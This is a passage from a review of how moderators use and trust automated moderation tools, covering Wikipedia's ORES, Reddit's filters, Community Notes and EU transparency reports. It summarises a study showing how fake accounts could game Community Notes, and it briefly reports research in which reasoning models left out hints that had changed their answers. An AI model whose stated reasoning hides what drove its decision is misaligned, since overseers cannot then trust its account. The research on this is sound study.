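Wang and Zhu measured local activity by counting how many people edited the same page in the two weeks or so before and after each edit. On the least active third of pages, the yellow flag raised reverts by about half a percentage point. On busier pages it had no detectable effect. The red flag raised reverts by 4.1 points on the least active pages and 2.3 on the others. One problem with this measure is that a revert can itself move an edit into a busier group, because the count includes people who arrived after the edit,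 including whoever reverted it.

TeBlunthuis describes this study as a replication of much of the earlier work. It supports part of the finding about registered editors, for whom the yellow flag again had a larger effect. But the difference was small and was reversed in medium-sized editions, and there was no significant difference for the orange or red flags.

Nobody has explained why the two studies differ so much on the size of the effect. One possible reason is that TeBlunthuis and colleagues worked out which threshold was in force when each edit was made, while Wang and Zhu's formula has one threshold for each flag in each edition. If some of these single thresholds were out of date for part of the period, Wang and Zhu would have looked for a jump in the wrong place and found a smaller one. However, their result for the yellow flag in larger editions is what one would expect of a flag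 that is off by default. The large effect that TeBlunthuis and colleagues found for the same flag is harder to explain.

### Attention or belief

A flag can lead to more reverts without making anyone trust the score. A patroller has to look at an edit before deciding to revert it, so the chance of a revert is:

*chance of a revert = v × r*

where *v* is the chance that someone looks at the edit and *r* is the chance that they revert it after looking. Suppose a flag triples reverts from 5.7% to 17.1%. It may have raised *v* from 0.3 to 0.9 and left *r* at 0.19. In that case, the flag only attracted attention, and patrollers judged the edit as they would have anyway. Or *v* may have stayed at 0.6 while *r* rose from 0.095 to 0.285, which would mean that the flag changed what patrollers believed about the edit. The number of reverts is the same either way.

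The two explanations make different predictions about other things:

| Situation | If the flag attracts attention | If the flag changes belief |
|---|---|---|
| Many people already watch the page | Little effect | About the usual effect |
| Someone has to judge every edit | No effect | Still an effect |
| A harmless edit gets a flag | Those who look judge it as usual | Those who look revert it more often |
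| The label's wording changes | Little difference | "Very likely damaging" leads to more reverts than "please check" |

The results for the lower flags mostly support the explanation that flags drew patrollers' attention to edits. The flags had a larger effect on edits by registered editors, which patrollers might otherwise have skipped, and on pages that few people were watching. Third parties rarely undid the extra reverts, which also suggests that patrollers were still using their own judgement.

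Other results are better explained by patrollers believing the flag than by the flag drawing their attention. The yellow flag had less effect on editors with user pages than on those without. Editors with user pages presumably get less scrutiny, so if the flag only drew attention, it should have affected them more. Edits just below the red threshold already have an orange flag, so a red flag should not make an edit much more noticeable, yet reverts rose at the threshold by seven percentage points in one study and three in the other. Bots could account for some of that rise, as could patrollers who filter the list to show only the red level.

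TeBlunthuis thinks both happen, since a flagged edit is easier to notice and also looks more likely to be damaging. That seems right, but it leaves open how much each effect contributes, which matters for preventing mistakes. If flags mainly attract attention, the greater danger is that nobody looks at damaging edits without a flag, whereas harmless edits with a flag are at greater risk if flags mainly change beliefs.

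Wikipedia could test whether patrollers believe the flags or only use them to choose which edits to look at. It could give patrollers a fixed queue in which they have to judge every edit, and show the flags on a random half. Everyone would look at every edit, so any difference in reverts would come from belief in the flags.

An accident in 2023 nearly provided such a test. While Wikimedia was moving the models to Lift Wing, Finnish Wikipedia began marking practically every edit as "very likely bad faith", including one that the model rated as almost certainly in good faith. On Czech Wikipedia, an editor saw the same label on every edit from an IP address. A flag on every edit cannot direct attention to any one of them, so a rise in Finnish reverts during those days would have suggested that patrollers believed the flags. The bug report does not include revert counts, but anyone could check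 them in Wikipedia's public edit history. Editors noticed the fault and reported it, so many of them probably disregarded the flags. The Czech error may have been harder to recognise, because many patrollers were already suspicious of edits from IP addresses.

### Overruling a wrong score

Call screeners at a child-welfare hotline have to decide on every call, so a score cannot influence them by determining which cases they see. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report concerns about the child again. The screener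 sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case.

If the placement score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A screener can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

A fault caused some of the model's inputs to appear wrongly as zero, so the screeners saw some scores that were too low or too high, though most were correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions in 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction. They left out cases in which the law required an investigation.

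The score changed which cases screeners sent for investigation, though the overall share stayed at about 45%. Among cases whose recalculated score would have earned the mandatory label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%. Some of this increase may be because screeners need a supervisor's approval to overrule the label, which makes following it easier.

Even so, screeners often overruled the label by not sending the case for investigation. They did this for 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of those shown by mistake, so they were somewhat better than chance at telling wrong labels from right ones. They still followed the other 57% of wrong labels, though not all of those decisions were errors, because a case can deserve investigation for reasons the score does not measure.

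Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. For cases that should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

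The social workers' findings support these choices. Among the families they investigated with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they opened a child-welfare case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners could have produced these results without suspecting a fault. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. A screener who gave some weight to both the score and the records would have departed from the score most often when it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn against treating agreement with the score as a measure of trust. A screener may accept that a family is at high long-term risk and still decide that this call does not warrant a visit.

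The study is a good argument for keeping the original evidence accessible. A Wikipedia patroller can open the edit and see what changed, but someone who sees only a Reddit account's tier has no comparable evidence to check it against.

The screeners managed without any explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of the model's inputs might have helped the screeners discover the fault, since they could have seen a zero where the records showed several earlier reports. But the screeners might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, and then they would have missed more of the high-risk cases.

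The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would perform equally well. The same question applies to Wikipedia, where many patrollers have probably never worked without flags.

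## Interviews and surveys: what moderators say they need to know

Wikipedia's edit history shows which flagged edits patrollers reverted, but not what else they wanted to know at the time. Researchers have asked moderators about this, mostly on Reddit and Wikipedia. Moderators want to know what mistakes to expect and what happened around a post more often than they want to see inside a model, which they rarely ask for. They also want some control over the threshold and want to make the final decision themselves.

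### A tool with nothing hidden

Moderators need more than the ability to see how a tool works. AutoModerator, Reddit's keyword tool, uses rules that moderators write and can read in full, rather than a learned score. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others about the tool. They concluded that moderators need audit tools to help them tune it, a place to share tools, and a better division of labour between people and software.

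The interviewees came from some of Reddit's largest communities, including r/politics and r/space, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). A rule against obscene words catches every one, even in a post that quotes a politician's obscene remark to discuss it. The person who posted it then has to ask a moderator to restore it. Anyone reading the rule can tell that this might happen, but not how often.

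In *ModSandbox*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2022) surveyed and interviewed Reddit moderators who use AutoModerator and found that they still spend a lot of time checking that it works as intended. According to the 2023 version, one of the main difficulties is that moderators cannot predict a rule's actual effect. Testing a rule on last month's posts would help.

Moderators also benefit from knowing what a tool cannot do. Robert Peck, who moderates the picture forums r/pics and r/aww, told MIT Technology Review that AutoModerator cannot analyse images. Peck uses it to check titles and look for patterns typical of spam accounts, and would be "lost without it".

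### What mistakes to expect, and where to set the threshold

Smith, Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people with a stake in ORES for *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020). Seven were editors, who had each made between 300 and 156,000 edits. The others were Wikimedia staff, an intern, outside researchers and volunteer developers. One editor, who understood little about ORES, compared it to a BMW, which people can drive without knowing how it works. This editor wanted only reviewers with a good record to be able to report whether flags were right or wrong.

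Italian Wikipedia already had something similar. Halfaker and Geiger describe a page that a volunteer set up there for patrollers to list the model's mistakes. Within hours, patrollers had noticed patterns and begun grouping the harmless edits it had flagged into themes. One theme was corrections to the verb "to have". The model's list of informal words included "ha" as laughter, but in Italian "ha" means "has". The developers took "ha" off the Italian list, and the new model was clearly better. The patrollers had found a fault in the model's inputs without looking at them. But a page like this can't give an error rate, because it contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed and reported.

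Smith and colleagues also report that editors preferred recall to precision. One editor gave the familiar reason that people check flagged edits before acting on them. It is less clear that patrollers in general agree. According to the paper's background section, reviewers value precision because it saves them from reading harmless edits. The second editor quoted in support of recall was making a different point, about giving bots leeway while people monitor them.

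An adjustable threshold is of limited use if the control is hard to understand. ORES-based tools let editors adjust a slider, and one editor told Smith and colleagues that they had found a setting that worked for them but did not know whether it would suit anyone else. The editor suggested a big button for showing only the good edits, only the bad ones or only those in the middle. Choosing a threshold also partly meant choosing what kind of work to do. A volunteer developer said that hunting vandals and helping well-meaning beginners require different frames of mind, and that someone who switches between them may become impatient with the beginners.

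### Context, and two meanings of "why"

Reddit's review queue now includes panels that show the surrounding discussion and the user's history. Moderators who have these panels told Bajpai and Chandrasekharan that they still leave the queue to look for the same information. Some also need facts that no panel would contain, such as a book forum moderator who searches the web to check whether a cover is real.

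Moderators disagree about how much context is fair to use. One respondent looks for a history of trolling in other communities before deciding whether a borderline comment was a joke. Another refuses to punish anyone for what they did elsewhere. If moderators had only a single account score that combined behaviour across the whole site, the second moderator would be unable to separate out what a user did in other communities.

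For *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators about forecasting which conversations will turn hostile. The administrators moderate talk pages, where editors discuss articles. In about an hour each, they described how they work and tried a prototype that ranked live conversations by the chance that the next comment would be uncivil.

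Three of the nine wanted to know how old each conversation was, since one that has been quiet for several days is probably over. The prototype already left out inactive conversations without indicating this to users, so a line of documentation might have addressed much of this request. Five wanted information about the participants, such as their usernames, time on the site or past activity. Schluger and colleagues were wary of providing this information because it could lead moderators to judge people by their records.

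Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES and was one of the people Smith and colleagues interviewed, had faced a similar choice. He kept editors' past warnings, which he called "rap sheets", out of the model, even though he thought this nearly doubled the number of edits that patrollers had to review. ORES does use whether an editor is registered and how experienced they are. Patrollers need a list of the model's inputs to know that past warnings would add information the score lacks and that inexperience is already counted. Such a list is much easier to provide than an explanation of how the model combines its inputs.

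Several administrators also wanted to know why a conversation might turn hostile, including which comment would set it off. They were asking about the behavior of the people involved rather than how the score was produced. Wikipedians use the term "civil POV pushing" for pressing an opinion politely and endlessly until somebody loses their temper. An administrator may be more lenient towards someone who swore after being provoked in this way. A faithful explanation could attribute a high score to the swearing and still leave out the provocation. Schluger and colleagues advise against using current forecasting models to assign blame.

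### The last word, and a reason for the person affected

One administrator would trust a browser plug-in that highlighted a heated discussion, but would be less inclined to trust one that told them to block someone. Participants in the ORES interviews also wanted people to make the final decision. When Smith and colleagues posted a draft of their findings on a Wikipedia forum, editors called human authority absolutely critical.

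In practice, Wikipedians are more flexible. They let a bot called ClueBot revert nearly certain vandalism without asking anyone, and one volunteer developer told Smith and colleagues that an accurate ORES bot would be fine if somebody had a "stop" button. On Reddit, a moderator of two communities with millions of members each told Bajpai and Chandrasekharan that people should "automate moderation away" and spend their time on community building. For obvious vandalism, being able to stop the software may be enough to give people the last word, while a decision to block a regular contributor seems to call for a person's judgement.

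One participant in *Automating Moderation on Reddit*, a discussion on the NixOS operating system's forum, made a similar distinction unprompted. This person, who had moderated elsewhere, expected AI to work well on spam but doubted that it would help with the difficult cases, in which moderators act on a long pattern of behaviour rather than a single post.

Somebody also has to justify a removal to the person affected. In these studies, people thinking about newcomers raise this concern more than patrollers do. A Wikimedia product manager told Smith and colleagues that new editors whose edits are removed should learn that an algorithm removed them, that the algorithm makes mistakes, and how to reach a human. The least experienced editor they interviewed wanted to know what was wrong with an edit and how to do it properly.

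AutoModerator can send authors a message about the problem it found, and MIT Technology Review reports that Jhaver considers these messages educational. A score is harder to turn into a message. Telling a newcomer "Your edit scored 0.92" does not help them write a better edit, and neither would a list of the model's calculations. The newcomer needs to know which rule they broke and where, and a moderator who has read the edit can tell them without knowing how the model flagged it.

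### When preference and performance differ

People's accounts of their own work can be inconsistent. One respondent to the Reddit survey advised new moderators to deal with reports from humans before anything from machines, but also said they always started with a queue that contained both.

Editors' preferences can also conflict with a model's test results. Basque Wikipedia had no record of quality ratings for its articles, so volunteers drafted a scale and worked with the ORES team to build a model. After a year, they complained that it gave too much weight to category links, which file an article under a subject. Halfaker and Geiger report that removing these links from the model made it slightly less accurate on test data, but editors found it closer to their idea of quality. The editors may have noticed something the test didn't measure, or they may have liked the new version because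 they had asked for it. Having them compare ratings from both versions without knowing which was which could settle this.

Moderators' interest in a tool is even weaker evidence of how good its scores are. In *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025) gave five Reddit moderators a browser extension that marked posts and comments worth rewarding. It chose them using a model that predicted whether an item would be in the top quarter by votes. The moderators were interested in the AI-based features, but the model was right about only 73.6% of comments. Always answering "no" would be right for about 75% of comments, since three-quarters are not in the top quarter. Given one comment from the top quarter and one from the rest, the model would rank them correctly only about 60% of the time.

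The people who take part in such studies are also probably not typical. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan looked for moderators among people who post in forums about moderating, then wrote to the teams of 1,400 communities. They received 110 responses from moderators of 100 communities, about 7% of those contacted. Their respondents had moderated for 5.1 years on average. Schluger and colleagues found their nine administrators by asking each one to recommend others, so all nine may belong to one circle of acquaintances. Smith and colleagues found it hard to recruit newcomers. Experienced moderators know which thread to open and whose history to check, which may be why they ask for context so often. A moderator in their first week might find an explanation more useful.

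### How trust forms and breaks

Moderators often begin by testing a tool on cases they can judge for themselves. Schluger and colleagues observed such a test when they had the administrators read several conversations without scores, form an opinion, and then look at the scores for each comment. The administrators generally said that the scores matched their intuition, and one planned to monitor the highest-scoring conversations because the score seemed "somewhat accurate". However, they reported this agreement after seeing the scores, when it is easy to remember a first impression as closer to the scores than it was.

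A short trial is also weak evidence. A tool that a moderator would agree with only 74% of the time still has about a 5% chance of matching their judgement on ten cases in a row. And moderators need the least help with familiar cases.

In the clearest disagreement, one administrator thought the prototype had scored a tense conversation too high because the angry person would probably just leave. The score could still have been accurate about the tension. Losing editors is also a problem for Wikipedia, so Schluger and colleagues suggest that a future tool could forecast outcomes besides hostile comments.

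Colleagues are another source of trust, though the evidence is less direct. In the Reddit survey, 58% of moderators reported consulting others while reviewing, but they asked about particular posts, not whether to believe a tool. In the more relevant NixOS discussion, one participant wanted a trial in which a moderator would check every post for mistakes and publish the data so that everyone could evaluate the AI for themselves. They added that the trial would not persuade anyone who distrusted that moderator's judgement.

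The developers of ORES saw opinion change among Dutch Wikipedia editors during a public discussion. Halfaker and Geiger report that editors at first rejected a model that would rate articles, saying that an algorithm could not measure the kinds of quality they cared about. Some changed their minds when they learned that it would use their own quality scale and examples from their own wiki. The tone changed immediately when editors heard that only people who turned the feature on would see it, and they approved a trial. Agreeing to a trial is not the same as trusting the model, but the editors agreed without learning how it worked.

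Moderators may stop using a tool for reasons unrelated to its scores. One editor told Smith and colleagues that they stopped using Huggle, a patrolling program that uses ORES, because its display of changes was hard to navigate and its automatic warnings took time to correct. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that everyone who stopped using Huggle distrusted the model.

None of these studies follows a moderator who lost trust in a tool after one bad flag. That reaction would usually be premature, because even if 95% of a tool's flags are right, there is a 64% chance of at least one wrong flag among the first 20. The best-documented loss of trust followed many mistakes by PatruBOT, a bot on Spanish Wikipedia that a volunteer had programmed to revert any edit ORES rated as more likely damaging than not. According to Smith and colleagues, only 25% of the edits flagged at this setting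 were damaging, so the bot would have undone three good edits for every bad one.

Confused editors asked the developers why ORES had scored their edits poorly. They blamed the model, although the immediate cause of the reverts was the bot's threshold. Spanish Wikipedians then checked the bot's reverts together on a public page and agreed that it should stop. Smith and colleagues write that the bot ran for weeks and that the community could not turn it off, but Halfaker and Geiger write that an administrator quickly stopped it by blocking its account. Both published accounts could be partly true if the community took weeks to decide on the block but the block itself was quick. In 2018 a new bot, SeroBOT, took over with a higher threshold, and it was still reverting vandalism when Halfaker and Geiger published their account two years later.

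## The record of deployed systems: open code, secret scores and stated reasons

Spanish Wikipedians could check PatruBOT's reverts because Wikipedia's edit history is public. On most other sites, outsiders can check only what the owner discloses.

| System | What the owner discloses | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's account score | Tier names and a few inputs | How accounts in each tier behave on a forum they moderate |
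| Community Notes | Code and ratings | How the model works, where it fails and how to attack it |
| Reddit's Rules Hub | A log of decisions, for moderators | How often the model agrees with the people who wrote the rule |
| Perspective | A score for any text they submit | Which texts it misjudges, but not why |

### A secret account score

Reddit's Contributor Quality Score gives moderators an account's tier and little else. KeyMentions calls the official explanation "the world's least helpful Help page".

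The Reputation Filter builds on this score. A Reddit employee posting as enthusiastic-potato announced it in 2024, in *Introducing the Reputation Filter, plus insights from our safety research*, as a way to catch spam without writing AutoModerator rules. Moderators who turn it on can choose a high-confidence setting, which holds only the riskiest posts in the review queue, or a low-confidence setting, which also holds less risky ones.

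The announcement names two of the filter's inputs, account verification and karma, the points that users earn from votes. It omits the other inputs, their weights and the error rate without giving a reason. The obvious motive is to prevent spammers from gaming the filter. Reddit used the same reason to justify masking the scores of posts, which was meant to stop vote manipulators from seeing what effect they were having. Robertson (2016) reported in *Reddit upvotes and downvotes are about to be less fictional* that Reddit later dropped the masking rules, which its founding engineer called "outdated, unnecessary".

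Account tiers are also not completely secret. Any moderator can have AutoModerator respond to a tier, so a spammer could presumably open a forum, post in it and learn their account's tier. They could then try different behaviour and see whether the tier changed. Marketers already have guides to the score, such as the one Postpone wrote for creators and brands.

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct hidden standards from past moderation decisions. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues used past removals on Reddit to identify the expressions that particular communities tend to remove. Their tables of expressions performed about as well as neural moderation models. They studied the unwritten standards of communities, not account tiers, but a spammer with enough accounts could try something similar.

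### Checking a claim about reversals

Reddit claims that moderators reverse the Reputation Filter's removals less often than removals based on AutoModerator's limits on karma and account age, but its announcement includes no figures. Even if the difference is real, it does not show that the filter makes fewer mistakes.

Moderators can reverse a removal only if they look at the post. Suppose the filter and the karma limits each hold back 1,000 posts, of which 200 are harmless. Moderators who use karma limits check and release half of the harmless posts, so their reversal rate is 10%. Those who use the filter check and release only a quarter, so their rate is 5%. The filter appears to make half as many mistakes, although both methods made 200. Moderators who use the filter might check less because their forum is busier or because they trust the filter more. In the second case, over-reliance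 would make the filter look better, as it could with ToxMod's accuracy chart.

The reversal rate also leaves out the spam that a filter misses. If a filter held back only ten blatant advertisements a month, its decisions would rarely be reversed, however much other spam it let through.

At a minimum, Reddit would need to publish how many posts each method held back, how many of those posts moderators reviewed and how many they released, separately for each confidence setting. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same posts. Moderators would then judge a random sample of the posts each method held back, without knowing which method had selected them. With about 435 posts per method, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 5%. A sample of the posts that neither method held back would show roughly how much spam both missed.

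A moderation team could run most of this test on its own forum, because the held posts are in its queue. But the team would not learn whether the result applied to other forums, or whether it was still true after Reddit changed the filter.

### What open code and data revealed

Anyone can rerun the Community Notes model, which is how researchers found that it has a second axis and puts notes in small languages at a disadvantage. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) also found that, after accounting for leniency and political position, the model gives every rater equal influence on a note's score, even though some people's ratings are much better indicators of quality than others'. It also places new raters near the political centre until it has enough data, so their support counts almost fully towards a note's score.

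Their solution gives each rater a number that measures how closely that person's ratings follow the model's estimates of note quality. They tested it on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, the new model matched the old one's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. No agreed list of good notes exists, so accuracy means consistency with other ratings. The change could therefore also reduce the influence of honest raters whose standards differ from the majority's.

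### How a group could fake agreement

Openness also helps people who want to manipulate the system. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group could make a note appear to have support from both sides. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X.

The group's accounts first rate existing notes so that the model places each account at a chosen position on the axis. To decide how each account should vote, the group trains a small network on X's public data to predict a note's position and score from its text. Then all the accounts rate the target note helpful, and the model treats this as agreement between people who usually disagree. In a simulation, 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 notes ended up spread along the axis between about −0.4 and 0.4.

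The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would lift recent notes above the 0.40 threshold. In their main result, fewer than ten would be enough for up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, assuming that the attackers can take any position between −1 and 1. Within the range that the simulated accounts reached, the figure is 7.0%. Most of these notes were not far below the median. Only 0.5% of notes in the lowest quarter were this easy to lift, and none that scored low enough for X to class them as not helpful.

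The analysis also showed that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. With the raters' positions fixed, the model in effect fits a line to the ratings plotted against position, and the note's score depends on the line's height at position zero. Suppose all of a note's raters so far are near −0.5 and like it. If someone at −1 then rates it unhelpful, the line slopes upwards more steeply and is higher at zero.

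Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as:

*cost = training the model + (accounts × cost per account) + (ratings × cost per rating)*

Training costs only about $30.50. A month of prepaid phone service for ten accounts costs about $30, since X requires a verified number, and ten ratings cost about 50 cents in labour.

These figures cover only the core model. The paper describes X's other safeguards but does not simulate them. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the axis, though the attack would supply those anyway. A bad note that became public would attract new ratings and might soon disappear. The share of low-scoring notes that a group could get published on X could therefore be much smaller than 10.7%,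 but nobody outside X can calculate it without running the attack against the complete system.

X has since added a safeguard based on this research. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the ordinary score. Attackers cannot choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000 per note.

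Suppressing all the notes from one side would take far more people. In simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a coordinated group had to make up about 20% of raters, or roughly 300,000 accounts on X, to block every helpful note of the kind it targeted. Smaller groups blocked some of the notes. Notes that the group did not target were unaffected, so a sudden fall in published notes from one side would be a warning sign that anyone could look for in the public data.

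### Whether secrecy protects a score

Hiding X's data might not stop the attack on Community Notes, though the attack is a good argument for secrecy because the attackers learn how to vote from that data. In the United States, the model's axis closely follows party politics, so a group could probably get accounts onto both sides by having half of them rate like committed Republicans and half like committed Democrats. Without the data, the group would find it harder to tell how close a note was to the threshold, so it might use more accounts than necessary. At $3 each, a few extra accounts would not discourage many attackers.

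Meta's experience also suggests that secrecy alone does not prevent manipulation. Laprevotte reports that Meta's closed version of Community Notes published only 6% of proposed notes. Meta concluded that the system was too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand to more countries. This is an imperfect test of secrecy because Meta started from X's published algorithm, so attackers knew roughly how the system worked.

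Secrecy probably helps most with signals that are easy to fake. If spammers learned that verifying an email address raised an account's tier, they would soon verify theirs, but five years of accepted posts is hard to fake even for someone who knows it counts. Reddit could publish a filter's error rate, purpose and date of last update while keeping its formula secret. These are among the facts moderators most need, and spammers would gain little from them.

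### A model that judges a rule's intent

Reddit's Rules Hub, which uses a language model to enforce a forum's written rules, gives moderators more information than the account score does. According to Reddit's description, quoted in Social Media Today, moderators choose which rules the model enforces and whether it sends a suspected violation to the queue, filters it or removes it. They can preview a rule before enabling it and read logs of how it performed afterwards.

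AutoModerator's users said they cannot predict what a new rule will do, and these features address that problem. If the model removes too much under "no low-effort posts", moderators can change the wording and check the preview again. They could also use a random sample from the log to estimate each rule's error rate on their own forum, though this would not show them the violations that the model missed.

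Many moderators are not convinced by Rules Hub. Scott, in *Reddit mods*, quotes one who reported on Reddit's forum for moderators that it could enforce only two of their community's eight rules, and called AutoModerator "load bearing". Reddit's vice-president of community replied that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator yet, but that moving communities to Rules Hub was still the goal. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Reddit plans to eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement tools and keep its other functions. Android Authority, citing The Verge, describes Rules Hub as optional, but that may change once Reddit replaces those tools.

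The figure of two rules out of eight comes from one moderator of one forum, and it measures how many rules the tool can handle, not how accurately it handles them. Still, some rules are poorly suited to a language model. If every title must begin with a tag, AutoModerator can check this exactly with a pattern that anyone on the team can read, and a language model would only add a chance of error. A limit of one post a week can't be checked from the post alone because it depends on the user's history.

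Software that identifies which rule a post broke could easily include that rule in a notice to the author. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* describes a more limited notice that Reddit has been testing, an automatic message to authors whose posts a moderator removed without giving a reason. The message links to the post but does not give the reason, and the test excludes posts that AutoModerator removed.

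### Models that write out their reasoning

Some moderation models produce a written argument as well as a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a site's policy and a post, then reasons about whether the post breaks the policy. Its weights are open, so a forum can download a copy and keep using it unchanged.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two other families of open-weight models, also take a policy as input. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this lets whoever writes the policy prompt define a violation, and that people track changes to prompts no better than companies track changes to models. A forum that edits its prompt without saving the old version could face the same unexplained changes in results as Perspective's users did.

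Detailed written reasoning can also leave out what determined the verdict. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models are now old, and neither was moderating content, so these percentages may not apply to a current safety model.

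A forum could run a similar test with account tiers by giving a model 200 borderline posts twice, once with the author's tier listed as "Highest" and once as "Lowest", under a policy that concerns only the text. Any difference in verdicts beyond the model's usual variation between runs would show that the tier had influenced them. If the model's stated reasoning in those cases discussed only the post's wording, moderators would know not to treat it as a full account of the decision.

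### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish figures about their automated systems. When a platform restricts someone's content, it must also send that person a statement of reasons that mentions any use of automation, and submit the statement to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million statements from eight large social media platforms in the second half of 2025.

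The Act also requires regular reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Online platforms must also report how many decisions they reversed after complaints. Those with more than 45 million users in the EU must break down their accuracy figures by official EU language.

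Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, criticised the word "accuracy" as too vague. The Act does not specify which posts to test or whose judgement counts as correct. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that are right, is also a poor measure when violations are rare.

The first reports to use the EU's standard template bear this out, because the template also asks for precision and recall. These are some of the platforms' own overall figures, as Trujillo and colleagues collected them:

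| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of content, about 10,800 of every million items broke the rules. The software caught 16 of these, a recall of 0.15%, and wrongly flagged two or three harmless items. Software that never flagged anything would have had almost the same accuracy, so the accuracy figure alone would not show how few violations YouTube's software caught. The recall is so low that YouTube may have calculated it in an unusual way, especially since it reports 99.96% for ads.

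The breakdown by language is patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the new format as a way for researchers, journalists and citizens to compare platforms and check the reports against the database. Such checks have already uncovered contradictions. According to *Trading nuance for scale?*, X claimed in its statements of reasons that all its moderation was manual, while its reports acknowledged automated tools. Trujillo and colleagues found that X still labelled nearly all its statements as non-automated. They also found that YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but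 the database contained only 170,000. A comparison like this shows that at least one record is incomplete or uses different definitions, but not which one.

Volunteer moderators get little from these disclosures. The Act's definition of content moderation, in the text published by the Council of the EU, covers activities "undertaken by providers" and does not mention volunteers. Statements of reasons go to the people whose content a platform restricted, and the reports mainly help regulators and researchers. Even with a reliable error rate for all German-language posts, the moderators of a German gardening forum would know little about the filter's mistakes there. Smaller platforms have only just begun to use the template. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), their first full reporting period is calendar year 2026.

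### What Perspective's users lose

As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running but is due to close in a few weeks. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and is not directly helping users move to another service. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

Outsiders could learn a lot about Perspective just by submitting text. Hartmann and colleagues describe tests in which it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Other researchers discovered that it processed only the first 501 characters of a comment, which the documentation did not mention. A moderator could therefore have seen a low score on a long comment that ended in a threat. But without knowing who had labelled the training data, nobody outside Jigsaw could establish why Perspective treated languages or dialects differently.

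After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to run new tests on it or recalculate old scores. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and they have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They published the scores with record identifiers but without the texts, some of which may no longer be available. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave to raters.

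Forums have to replace a working tool, and the alternatives have problems too. Detoxify, a popular open model trained on data that Jigsaw released, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's free moderation service lets users request the "latest" model, which OpenAI can change without changing the name. On Discourse's support forum, one forum owner wrote that Perspective was their only toxicity tool because Gemini Flash 2.0, a general language model, had not been good enough, and someone else suggested trying a newer version.

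A forum cannot assume its old threshold will suit a new tool, because a score of 0.8 from another model may mean something different. While Perspective still works, the forum could score 1,000 recent posts with both tools and have moderators judge them without seeing either score. If Perspective flags 60 posts at the forum's usual threshold and 45 of them break the rules, its precision is 75%. The forum could then find the threshold at which the new tool is also 75% precise and compare how many violations each tool catches.
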